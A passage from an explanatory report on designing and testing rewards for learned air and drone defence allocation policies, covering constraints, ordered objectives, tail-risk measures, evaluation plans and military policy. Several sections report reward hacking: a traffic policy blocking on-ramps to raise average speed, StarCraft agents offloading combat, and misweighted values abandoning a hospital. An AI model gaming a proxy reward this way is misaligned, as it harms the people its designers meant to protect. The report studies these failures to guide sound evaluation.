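All these tests took place in simulation. Only the last one concerned defence allocation, and it didn't involve training a policy on a reward. Other researchers may have tried ordered objectives and tail-risk measures in air defence, since both are standard tools in other fields.

### Floors and reserves as constraints

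A constrained Markov decision process keeps damage as the quantity to minimise but adds limits. A designer might require every asset to survive at least 60% of attacks, or the defence to finish a raid with some interceptors left. The policy, π, then minimises

D(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

where D is the expected damage, Cₖ is the expected amount of something the designer wants to limit, such as losses of asset k, and dₖ is the limit.

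Training algorithms often handle the limits by adding them to the objective, each with a multiplier, λₖ, that cannot be negative. This is the Lagrangian form:

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over π of [D(π) + Σₖ λₖ · (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)]

While the policy exceeds a limit, training raises that limit's multiplier, which increases the penalty for exceeding it. When the policy is well within the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero. Training therefore finds the penalty weight by trial and error.

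In the earlier example, the assets have values of 10, 5 and 2, one threat is heading for each, and the defence has three shots that each succeed 70% of the time. Minimising damage leaves the last asset undefended. If the designer requires every asset to survive at least 60% of attacks, the multiplier effectively adds to the last asset's value. Once the multiplier reaches 1, the asset counts as 3 instead of 2, and a shot at its threat becomes worthwhile. If the defence later gets a fourth shot, it will protect the asset even without the multiplier, so the multiplier can fall back to zero, whereas a value raised by hand would stay too high.

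These limits hold only on average. One shot gives the last asset a 70% chance of survival, which is more than the 60% the designer asked for, so the best policy under this limit leaves the asset undefended in one attack out of seven. This brings its survival rate down to exactly 60% and reduces the expected damage from 5.1 to 5.0. A commander who wants the asset defended every time needs a hard rule that blocks the other choices, much as Palmas's simulator blocks the policy from choosing drones that are already down. A hard rule also suits an ammunition reserve, but someone has to decide when the defence may use the reserve.

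A constraint can also replace the invented penalty of 2.5 per shot from the earlier discussion of ammunition. If the designer limits the defence to an average of two shots per raid, training raises the penalty from zero until it passes 2.1, where the third shot stops being worthwhile. A commander can probably judge a number of interceptors more easily than a penalty. The learned penalty then roughly indicates how much extra damage results from keeping interceptors in reserve.

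Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, trained a simulated radar to divide its time between tracking known targets and scanning for new ones. They limited the share of time it could spend on tracking, and after each time slot they updated the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + α · (share of time spent tracking − limit))

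where α sets the size of the adjustment. They report that the policy kept to its time budget and gave more time to the targets that needed it. Radar time is scarce, as interceptors are, but the radar gets a fresh supply in every slot, while an interceptor fired now is gone. The constraint also replaced only one of the designer's choices. Lu and colleagues still had to set a priority for each target and decide how many units of tracking error a missed target was worth.

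Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to choosing constraints. This is true, but some constraints are easier to choose than reward weights. For example, the U.S. Army's protection levels are already requirements for individual assets.

A designer can also set limits that no policy can meet. For example, three shots cannot give all three assets an 80% chance of survival. With such a limit, the multipliers keep rising and the original asset values matter less and less. Anyone using this method should therefore check which limits the finished policy meets.

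### Putting goals in order

An ordered objective ranks the goals, and a lower goal counts only once the policy has met the higher one. The designer can rank a hospital above depots without having to say how many depots the hospital is worth.

Ranking the goals strictly can lead to extreme allocations. If the first goal is to give the most valuable asset the best possible chance of survival, all three shots go to its defence. Its chance of being lost falls from 9% to 2.7%, but the other two assets are certain to be lost, and the expected damage rises from 4.4 to 7.27. The lower goals would matter only when allocations tie on the higher ones, which is rare because another shot nearly always adds a little protection.

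A more practical version sets a level at which the higher-priority goal counts as met. If the most valuable asset must survive 90% of attacks, two shots are enough, because they give it a 91% chance of survival, and the third can defend the next asset. If the level is 92%, the asset needs all three shots and the other two assets are left undefended. Simulators are unlikely to estimate survival to within one percentage point, so a designer should test nearby levels before choosing one.

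Checking whether the goals conflict can also help. Chen and colleagues prove that when the threats are identical, or when there are at most two shots per round, spreading shots evenly is best for all three of their goals: clearing the threats quickly, stopping all of them by a deadline and not wasting shots. In those cases, the order of the goals makes no difference.

With unequal threats and more shots, the deadline can change the best allocation. Chen and colleagues show that, for two such threats, a later deadline shifts the best first-round allocation towards the harder one, whether the objective is to stop both threats in time or to avoid waste.

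Their model also requires the defence to use every available shot in every round. A policy can avoid firing twice at the same threat, but it cannot save ammunition by holding fire. To make saving interceptors the second priority, a designer would need a simulator that lets the defence hold fire.

### Judging a policy by its bad cases

Suppose one policy loses 4 units of value in every attack, while another loses 35 units in one attack out of ten and nothing in the others. The second has the lower average loss, 3.5, so an objective that simply sums damage favours it. A commander who could absorb repeated losses of 4 but could not recover from a loss of 35 would prefer the first.

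Conditional value at risk measures this difference. It is the average loss in the worst share of cases, and the designer chooses the share.

| Share of attacks counted, worst first | Policy that always loses 4 | Policy that loses 0 or 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 35 |
| 20% | 4 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 4 | 3.5 |

The second policy looks better only if the designer counts more than 87.5% of attacks. For a share α, the measure can also be written as

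min over c of [c + (1/α) · average of max(0, loss − c)]

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a method based on this formula in 2000. The method is useful in training because an algorithm can adjust c and the policy together without first sorting the attacks from best to worst. For the second policy and a share of 20%, the best c is 0, and the formula gives 3.5 / 0.2 = 17.5.

A designer might expect this measure to spread protection more evenly, but in the three-asset example it does the opposite.

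| Shots for the assets valued at 10, 5 and 2 | Average damage | Average damage in the worst 10% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One, one and one | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| Two, one and none | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Three, none and none | 7.27 | 9.7 |

Losing the most valuable asset accounts for most of the damage in the worst attacks. A policy that minimises damage in the worst tenth of attacks therefore concentrates on defending that asset and gives up the other two. If the designer wants every asset defended, a minimum level of protection for each one expresses that aim better.

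Training on only the worst cases also leaves less data to learn from. Of Palmas's 500 test attacks, 50 are in the worst tenth but only five are in the worst hundredth. Some of the worst simulated attacks may be impossible for any defence to stop, so training would focus on the attacks where it can improve results least. Bates and colleagues reported the worst 5% of results in their cyber-defence experiments, but they used this figure to evaluate policies, not to train them.

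### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations and much weaker evidence elsewhere.

Their method needs the written reward, a model of the situations the designer had in mind, and a set of possible true rewards. It assumes that the designer was reasonably good at the job:

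P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the designer's situations get about equal probabilities, even if they lead to different behaviour everywhere else.

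The asset values discussed earlier show why this could matter in defence. Values of 10, 5 and 2, of 10, 9 and 1, and of 10, 1 and 0.5 all lead to the same best use of three shots. If a designer wrote down 10, 5 and 2 and tested only attacks with three shots, the test results say little about which set they really meant. A fourth shot then exposes the disagreement:

| Where the fourth shot goes | Damage if the values are 10, 5 and 2 | Damage if they are 10, 9 and 1 | Damage if they are 10, 1 and 0.5 |
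|---|---|---|---|
| First asset | 3.77 | 3.97 | 1.07 |
| Second asset | 3.35 | 2.71 | 1.49 |
| Third asset | 3.00 | 3.90 | 1.35 |

A policy that uses the written values as given would defend the third asset. One that plans for the worst of the three possibilities would fire again to defend the second, because expected damage is then at most 3.35. If there is time, the system could also ask the commander.

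Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's reward favoured short routes and preferred dirt paths to grass, but it did not cover lava because the training map had none. On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that followed the reward literally often drove into it. With inverse reward design and worst-case planning, the robot reliably avoided the lava as long as its inputs identified each type of terrain.

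Both the literal robot and the one using inverse reward design did worse when a classifier had sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. Inverse reward design then had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which made it harder to work out how uncertain that reward was. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one patch of lava as a target. A defence system that forces every object into a known payload class could similarly mislabel an unfamiliar threat.

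Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, and the robot's choices depend on which outcome the designer treats as zero reward. The method also has to solve many planning problems to judge the possible rewards, which would be slow in a detailed simulation. If none of the possible rewards counts harm to a neighbouring village, the method cannot take that harm into account.

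Inverse reward design is still cited, but the more recent studies discussed here do not build on it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues cite it as one of several ways to infer the true reward, then take a different approach.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues limit how far training can move away from a policy that people already trust, instead of trying to recover the true reward. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it at least roughly rises and falls with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the trusted one.

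In one example, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their main theorem gives a guarantee based on how far the new policy has moved:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

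Gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The correlation, r, lies between 0 and 1. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is zero if both policies reach the same situations and make the same choices equally often. It grows quickly if the new policy often does things the trusted one rarely does. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.5. If √χ² is 0.6, the true reward has risen by at least 0.175. If √χ² is 1, the lower bound is negative, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² during training.

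Comparing the whole situations that a new policy and a trusted policy lead to is useful because small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose a defence has eight interceptors and the trusted policy fires at 5% of steps. A new policy that fires at 10% of steps makes the same choice as the trusted one most of the time. After 100 steps, though, the new policy has usually run out of interceptors, while the trusted policy has about three left.

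The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, where higher numbers are better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

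The penalty for departing from the trusted policy prevented the collapse in every case. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in epidemic control. The proxy for epidemic control left out the political cost of restrictions, and staying near the trusted policy could not correct for that omission.

For each simulation, these results use the penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) that a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

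Liu and colleagues' own method trains the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example above, with √χ² at 0.6, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.175 to about 0.20. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five simulations. Because the training directly targets the worst case, these results partly just confirm that it worked.

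A more informative test scored the policies on features that the proxy left out. The general version of the method lost little, but a version that assumed a fixed list of features did worse. Both versions still require a guess at the correlation, and the chosen settings ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

In missile defence, the trusted policy might be a simple rule such as firing one interceptor at each missile. But the guarantee covers only choices that the trusted policy sometimes makes, and this rule always makes the same one. The designer would have to add some randomness to the rule or compare the two policies only by the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues show that comparing states is enough when the reward doesn't depend directly on the action, as in a reward based only on damage.

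The penalty also discourages changes that the designer wants. If the trusted rule spreads its fire evenly, the penalty will discourage the policy from leaving a minor asset undefended, even when the commander would accept that to protect a hospital.

### Letting the commander change the goal

A designer can also leave part of the objective open until the policy is in use. One way is to train a separate policy for each of several sets of asset values, or a single policy that takes the values as an input. The commander can then compare the results of different values before choosing among them.

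In the three-asset example, if the first two values are fixed at 10 and 5 and the third varies from 0 to 5, the best allocation is always either the even spread or the one that abandons the least valuable asset. The commander would only have to choose between those two.

Policies trained on weighted sums can miss useful compromises. Suppose one policy loses nothing at town A and 10 at town B, another does the reverse, and a third loses 6 at each. Whatever weights the designer gives the two towns, one of the first two policies has a lower weighted loss than the third. A commander who could not accept a loss of 10 at either town would want the third policy, but would never see it. The designer could find it by setting a limit on the loss at each town.

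*AI Fire Support Officer* (Lee, Eom and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated South Korean system that takes the commander's goal as an input and chooses ammunition to use against ground targets. The task is attack rather than defence. The commander specifies how much of a target's strength should remain, and the reward is highest when the damage matches that request. The reward falls twice as fast for too little damage as for too much.

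Lee and colleagues call their method "reward-adaptive" because the policy learns by imitating only the recorded decisions whose reward exceeds a threshold. The reward formula itself does not change. The policy met the commander's request, within a margin, in 90.5% of test cases when the recordings came from an expert-level program. With weaker decisions mixed in, its success rate was 81.6%, compared with less than 70% for the other learning methods that used the mixed recordings.

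The reward also deducts a fixed penalty when the policy breaks one of three ammunition rules. The policy followed these rules in 100%, 98.4% and 97.9% of cases. The rule with the lowest rate restricts which ammunition each unit can use, and a simulator could enforce it completely by blocking forbidden choices.

An air-defence version might let the commander set a protection level for each asset. But the assets would compete for the same interceptors, so the commander could easily request a combination that the defence cannot provide. Lowering the reward because an asset was safer than requested would also make little sense, unless the extra safety wasted interceptors. Each of Lee and colleagues' test cases involves a single decision, so the results provide no evidence about saving ammunition for later. The success rate also measures only whether the policy did what the commander asked, not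 whether the request was sensible.

### Stating part of the goal in words

Autenrieb and Ostermann give part of the objective to a language model as written instructions. They ask the model to put high-priority assets first, to prefer targets that are close and will arrive soon, and to keep the existing assignments unless a change is "clearly advantageous". The prompt also includes numbers, such as priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for three assets. The designer no longer sets weights for distance, urgency and priority, but the model still has to trade these factors off against each other, and nobody can look up the rates it uses.

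In the one scenario Autenrieb and Ostermann describe, ten interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached an asset. The targets did not manoeuvre, and there was an interceptor for each, so the model never had to choose which asset to leave undefended. Conventional assignment algorithms did about as well. In the published procedure, one of those algorithms makes the first assignment and the prompt discourages changes, so a model that repeated the assignment it received might also have succeeded. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

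Slow answers would also be a problem in a fast attack. Each answer took one to two seconds, which in Palmas's simulation would allow at most about five decisions before the fastest drones arrived.

Written instructions could be useful for exceptions that are awkward to express as values, such as a school that will be empty until Monday. They are less useful for settling how much one asset is worth compared with another. With three shots and three assets, an instruction to put the most important asset first could mean defending it with two shots or all three. Expected damage is 4.4 with two shots and 7.27 with three. A more capable model might flag the ambiguity, but the commander would still have to decide whether the extra safety for one asset is worth leaving the other two undefended.

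## How can an evaluator tell whether a policy defends what was meant?

In the earlier example with three threats and three shots that each succeed 70% of the time, the values should be 10 for the hospital, 5 for the power station and 2 for the depot. Suppose the designer enters 2 for the hospital and 10 for the depot by mistake. Training then works perfectly, and the policy fires two shots to defend the depot, one to defend the power station and none to defend the hospital.

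The expected damage as measured by the reward is still 4.4, the lowest that three shots can achieve. With the correct values, it is 11.7, more than twice the damage expected from firing one shot at each threat. An evaluator who checks only the reward would approve a policy that loses the hospital in every attack.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about policies that defend computer networks. Average reward shows how well a policy has optimised its reward function, but not whether that function is right, so evaluators need measurements that don't depend on the reward.

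### Hits, people and ammunition

The simplest such measurement is the number of hits on each asset. The hits must not be multiplied by the written values, because that brings the mistake back in. In the example, an evaluator would be alarmed to read that the hospital was destroyed in 100% of attacks, but not that the weighted damage was 2 at the hospital, 1.5 at the power station and 0.9 at the depot.

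The same counts are useful for assessing the worst attacks, but measuring rare losses takes many trials. If a site takes no hits in 500 simulated attacks, the number used in Palmas's evaluation, the true hit rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence limit. An evaluator would need about 600 attacks without a hit to show that the rate is no higher than one in 200.

Evaluators should also record how many interceptors are left after the first raid and then run a second raid without resupply, even if the policy was trained only on single raids. Palmas's simulation has no ammunition limit, so they would have to add one first.

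An evaluator can also use measures that were kept out of training, such as estimated casualties, friendly aircraft shot down or days of lost port capacity. Ideally, someone other than the reward's designer would choose them. They stop being an independent check if the designer keeps revising the reward until they improve. Picking the version with the best score also tends to overstate performance, even if no version is really better than the others. If 20 versions are equally good and each test score has a standard error of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too favourable on average. A final set of attacks and measures should therefore be hidden from the designer until the design work is finished.

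Measures taken from the simulator used for training also share its errors. Hicks and colleagues warn that policies trained in crude simulators may learn from artefacts of the simulation, then behave badly and unpredictably in the real world. They recommend checking a simple simulator against a more realistic one. For cyber defence, the realistic version can run the actual software on virtual machines. Researchers in one British programme had some success moving a policy from a simulator to a more realistic system, but the move took considerable engineering work. Air defence has no equally cheap substitute for real drones and interceptors.

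### Was it the reward or the training?

When a policy fails one of these tests, one way to find out what to fix is to use the written reward to score an allocation that the commander prefers.

In the hospital example, the commander would fire two shots to defend the hospital and one to defend the power station. Under the mistaken values, this allocation has an expected damage of 11.7, compared with 4.4 for the trained policy's. The reward ranks the wrong allocation higher, so more training won't fix this. If the commander's allocation had scored better, the reward would have ranked the two correctly and the fault would lie in the training, as it did with some of Summers's missile-defence policies.

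The comparison is more informative if the evaluator also knows the best possible score. SERC (2021), a US research centre for systems engineering, includes "validation with known solutions" in a test framework for reinforcement learning. The framework's example is a high-speed aerospace vehicle, but small defence problems have known solutions too. There are only ten ways to divide three identical shots among three threats, so an evaluator can check them all. If a policy can't find the best one, there is little reason to trust it against fifty drones. Finding it is weaker evidence that the policy will handle the larger problem, which may be much harder to learn.

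Rules of thumb can serve as baselines when nobody can calculate the optimum. Several are better than one. They should receive the same sensor information as the policy, because otherwise the comparison partly measures differences in information.

The number of training runs also matters. Testing one trained policy against a thousand attacks shows how well that policy performs, but another run with the same reward could produce a different policy. Hicks and colleagues say that statistically valid results require several independent training runs, so an evaluator choosing between two rewards needs several runs for each. Approving a system for use requires testing the exact policy it will contain, and testing again if anyone retrains it.

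### Changing one part at a time

An evaluator can learn what each part of a reward does by removing that part, retraining the policy and comparing the results. The comparison has to use the same measures for every version, and those measures have to be independent of the reward, because changing the reward also changes the scale of its scores.

An evaluator could alter four parts of Palmas's one-term reward: the zone values, the drones' explosive power, the division by the worst possible damage, and the discount. If retraining with the same value for all three zones left the hits on each zone unchanged, the original values had no visible effect on the policy. Training each of the four altered versions five times would take 20 runs, or 1.6 billion steps at the run length Palmas used.

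An evaluator who removes one part of a reward at a time can overlook parts that do the same job. Suppose a reward penalises damage and also gives a bonus for each interception. A policy might behave much the same if either part were removed, although it would learn nothing if both were. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that neither part mattered.

Swapping two asset values is a more direct test of whether the policy follows them. Protection should move to the asset whose value has gone up. If it doesn't, the positions of the effectors or the sizes of the assets may be determining the result. A smaller change in value may rightly leave the allocation as it was. In the three-asset example, raising the lowest value from 2 to 2.9 should change nothing, while raising it to 3.1 should gain that asset a shot.

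The evaluator should also change the attack. Hicks and colleagues note that learned policies are often brittle when conditions shift even modestly, and that training against one fixed attacker makes brittleness more likely. They recommend using varied attackers that switch strategy and adapt. They also recommend simulating ordinary users, because a policy trained without them may protect the network by disrupting everyone's work. In air defence, the closest equivalent to these users is friendly air traffic.

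### A test plan for a drone defence

For a weighted-damage reward in a simulator like Palmas's, the tests could be combined as follows.

| Test | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Results by zone | Count hits and casualties in each zone, without the zone values | A zone takes more hits than its commander accepted |
| Bad cases | Repeat the counts for the worst 5% of attacks | One zone suffers most of the extra harm |
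| Ammunition | Limit the stock and add an unannounced second raid | The policy has nothing left for the second raid |
| Baselines | Nearest-drone, priority-zone and greedy rules, plus small problems with known answers | A simple rule does as well |
| Parts of the reward | Retrain with equal zone values, equal payloads, no division or no discount | A part meant only to help learning changes who gets protected |
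| Swapped values | Retrain with the values 2 and 10 exchanged | Protection doesn't follow the values |
| Different attacks | Use 10 to 50 drones, lighter payloads, decoys and friendly aircraft | Results worsen much more than they do for the greedy rule |

Testing a swarm of more than 50 drones would require a different network from Palmas's.

The people responsible for each zone should write down how many hits they would accept before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the policy achieves. They also need to know what is possible, which they can estimate by training a separate policy to defend only that zone. If even that policy lets through two hits per attack, a limit of one is probably unrealistic with the existing effectors.

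A policy could pass all of these tests and still fail in a way that nobody thought to measure. Automated methods might help find such failures, but *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes systematic approaches to detection as limited. It is still worth having experienced officers watch recordings of simulated attacks, since researchers discovered by watching recordings that the StarCraft agents were leaving the fight to the game's built-in program.

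### Guidance from cyber defence

The April 2026 guidance by Hicks and colleagues covers the whole process of building a training environment. It came out of an online workshop in November 2025, where 25 experts from universities, industry and government wrote answers to set questions and discussed them. The organisers then looked for recurring themes.

Under the guidance, designers should first specify the problem, including which assets need protection, what the attacker wants, what the defenders can do and what counts as success. They should then justify the reward function in terms of the defensive objective and document their reasons. Hicks and colleagues warn that a reward function can accidentally give very different outcomes the same value, such as restoring a user's computer and restoring an operational server. They also ask designers to justify the episode length, because short episodes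 bias the policy towards short-term gains.

To evaluate a policy that defends a computer network, they recommend recording which computers the attacker reaches, how often and by what kind of attack, and where the policy acts most. These records should come from the simulated network, independently of the reward. In a drone defence, the equivalents would be the number of hits on each zone and the share of shots used to defend it.

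This is expert advice, and Hicks and colleagues do not test whether teams that follow it build better policies. Some of it rests on the same research group's earlier work. For example, they recommend simple, sparse rewards where possible, and their co-author Bates is the lead author of the cyber-defence experiments that support this. The case for documenting a reward and measuring outcomes separately is stronger, because it doesn't depend on one set of experiments and applies to air defence with little change.

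### Keeping a record of the reward

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers record their decisions in a Reward Report and keep it up to date. The report would explain what feedback the system learns from, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they thought the chosen states, actions and rewards were appropriate. It would also state when it needs revising, for example after an evaluation or a change in the system's surroundings.

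Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risks of reinforcement learning come largely from how people specify the task, so checking a system's outputs afterwards is not enough. They group the risky choices under four headings: how far ahead the system looks, how designers define rewards, what information they leave out, and whether several agents learn at once. In a drone defence, the discount factor and episode length would come under the first heading.

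A report on Palmas's simulation might record that one zone has a value of 2, who chose that value, how it affected the policy's treatment of the zone, and whether the people responsible for the zone agreed. The report might also require a review whenever the zone's use changes, so that someone would have a reason to change the value if, for example, a hospital moved into a building that the simulator treats as a depot.

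The proposal is meant for civilian uses such as social media, transport and energy. Gilbert and colleagues want outside parties to be able to audit the reports and challenge them in court. A military version couldn't be that open, since an attacker could use a list of asset values to work out which sites the defence was likely to abandon. An inspector with the right security clearance could still read it. But a report is only useful if someone compares it with the policy's behaviour, because the designer who swapped the hospital and the depot might well have written a sensible justification for the values they thought they had entered.

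### Who would recognise a bad plan?

The evaluator also has to know what good defence looks like. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for mission planning in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND report for the US Air Force. They used in-house modelling software to plan routes for a group of aircraft entering enemy airspace, then compared AI with a conventional optimisation method.

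Scholl and colleagues report that AI typically produced worse plans than optimisation, but could respond better when the situation changed. They don't find the worse plans surprising, because optimisation is designed for well-defined, static problems. They recommend training AI specialists who also have a deep understanding of mission planning. People without that background may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so may be unable to write a suitable reward. Zhang and colleagues had already warned, based on RAND's simulated air missions of 2020, that rewards can change behaviour in unexpected ways.

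Review by both a programmer and an air-defence officer is safer than review by either alone. The programmer might see an undefended depot as an obvious fault, while the officer might see a sound preferential defence. The officer might also object to a small delay in firing that the programmer hadn't noticed.

Bunch and colleagues looked at the risks of using reinforcement learning to help command larger operations. They found published solutions to many individual problems, but none that covered all those a broad military application would probably have. They also point out that the training becomes harder to specify precisely as the task gets broader. They expect the US Department of Defense to struggle to recruit and keep people with the right skills.

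They also suggest that trust may limit reinforcement learning to processes that people already carry out, because people can't reasonably evaluate much larger ones. Officers already make defence allocation decisions, so they can judge a policy's choices in a small attack. They would find it much harder to judge 200 assignments made in five seconds, so for attacks of that size evaluators have to rely mostly on counts of hits and casualties.

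### What military rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), calls for realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. It also calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

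Some autonomous weapons also need review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts certain defensive systems, including weapons that protect occupied bases from sudden or saturating attacks under an operator's supervision. A drone defence could therefore fall under the general testing rules but not need the senior review. A tool that only ranks targets for a person to choose from might not count as an autonomous weapon. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people disagree about what the term covers.

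President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, and the deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that he was concerned about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what safeguards would apply if the update shortened testing. In late 2026, it was still unclear from public reports whether the department had issued a new version.

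The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024) sets requirements for dependable AI throughout a system's life. NATO's principles of responsible use (2021) call for testing within well-defined uses and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

None of these three documents appears to set specific requirements for reward functions. They mainly address how a system behaves and who is responsible for it. A good test under these rules could still expose a bad reward, but only if someone has separately written down what the system should protect, because it is hard to test whether a system works as intended when the reward is the only record of the intention.

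Rules that speed up approval make this more important. Under a US memorandum on counter-drone systems, officials are to reuse relevant test data, and interim approvals are allowed when testing supports a low or manageable risk. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of guidance with the same aim (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

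This rule is reasonable for conventional equipment, since repeating an identical test wastes time. But new asset values could change which sites a learned policy leaves undefended, even if the weapons, sensors and user interface stay the same. The rule is therefore safe only if officials treat a changed reward as a material change.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, out of more than 300 in development. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The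 survey doesn't show that any of the systems behaved badly, but a policy that nobody monitors could keep outdated asset values for years.

### Approval in seconds

An operator approving the policy's rankings in Palmas's simulation would have about five seconds before the first drones arrived. If the operator needed two seconds to check a ranking, the policy would produce 20 newer ones in that time, and the fastest drones would fly 60 metres. The operator could therefore check about two rankings before the first hit.

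A ranked list also hides the most important decision here, the choice of which zone to leave undefended. It shows only which drones the defence should engage first. Every list might look reasonable, since each puts a dangerous drone at the top. The operator would have to notice over the whole attack that drones heading for the depot never reached the top of the list.

Suppose 2% of a policy's recommendations are bad, and a hurried operator rejects 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator rejects 12 bad ones and 49 good ones. If every rejection of a bad recommendation prevents its harm, the review is worthwhile only when a bad recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true when the bad recommendation is to shoot down a friendly airliner, but it is less likely when it is a slightly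 poor choice between two drones.

Scholl and colleagues recommend a different division of work for mission planning. The policy suggests an immediate response, and operators use the time it gains to make a better plan with their usual methods. This suits an aircraft that has to avoid a newly discovered missile site and can change course again a few minutes later, but a defence can't take back an interceptor it has already fired.

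The time pressure may lead armed forces to replace human approval with supervision. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, which first reported the change, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The difference between approval and supervision matters most when the operator does nothing, because a system that needs approval then holds fire, while one that only allows a veto shoots.

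Evaluators can test either arrangement by putting deliberately bad recommendations into simulated attacks and counting how many the operators catch in the time available. The tests should include different kinds of error. Operators might spot a friendly aircraft, especially if they have information that the policy lacks, but they can't be expected to tell from a list of drones that the policy weighs a hospital wrongly against a depot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to assess a single object and still accepted the system's mistaken classification.

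Commanders have much more time before an attack than during one. They could use it to review the expected hits on each site, compare several sets of values and decide which sites the policy may leave undefended. During the attack, the operator could focus on facts missing from the simulator, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A display showing the warning "the depot will be undefended" would be more useful than a longer ranking, provided the operator had the authority and time to change the allocation.
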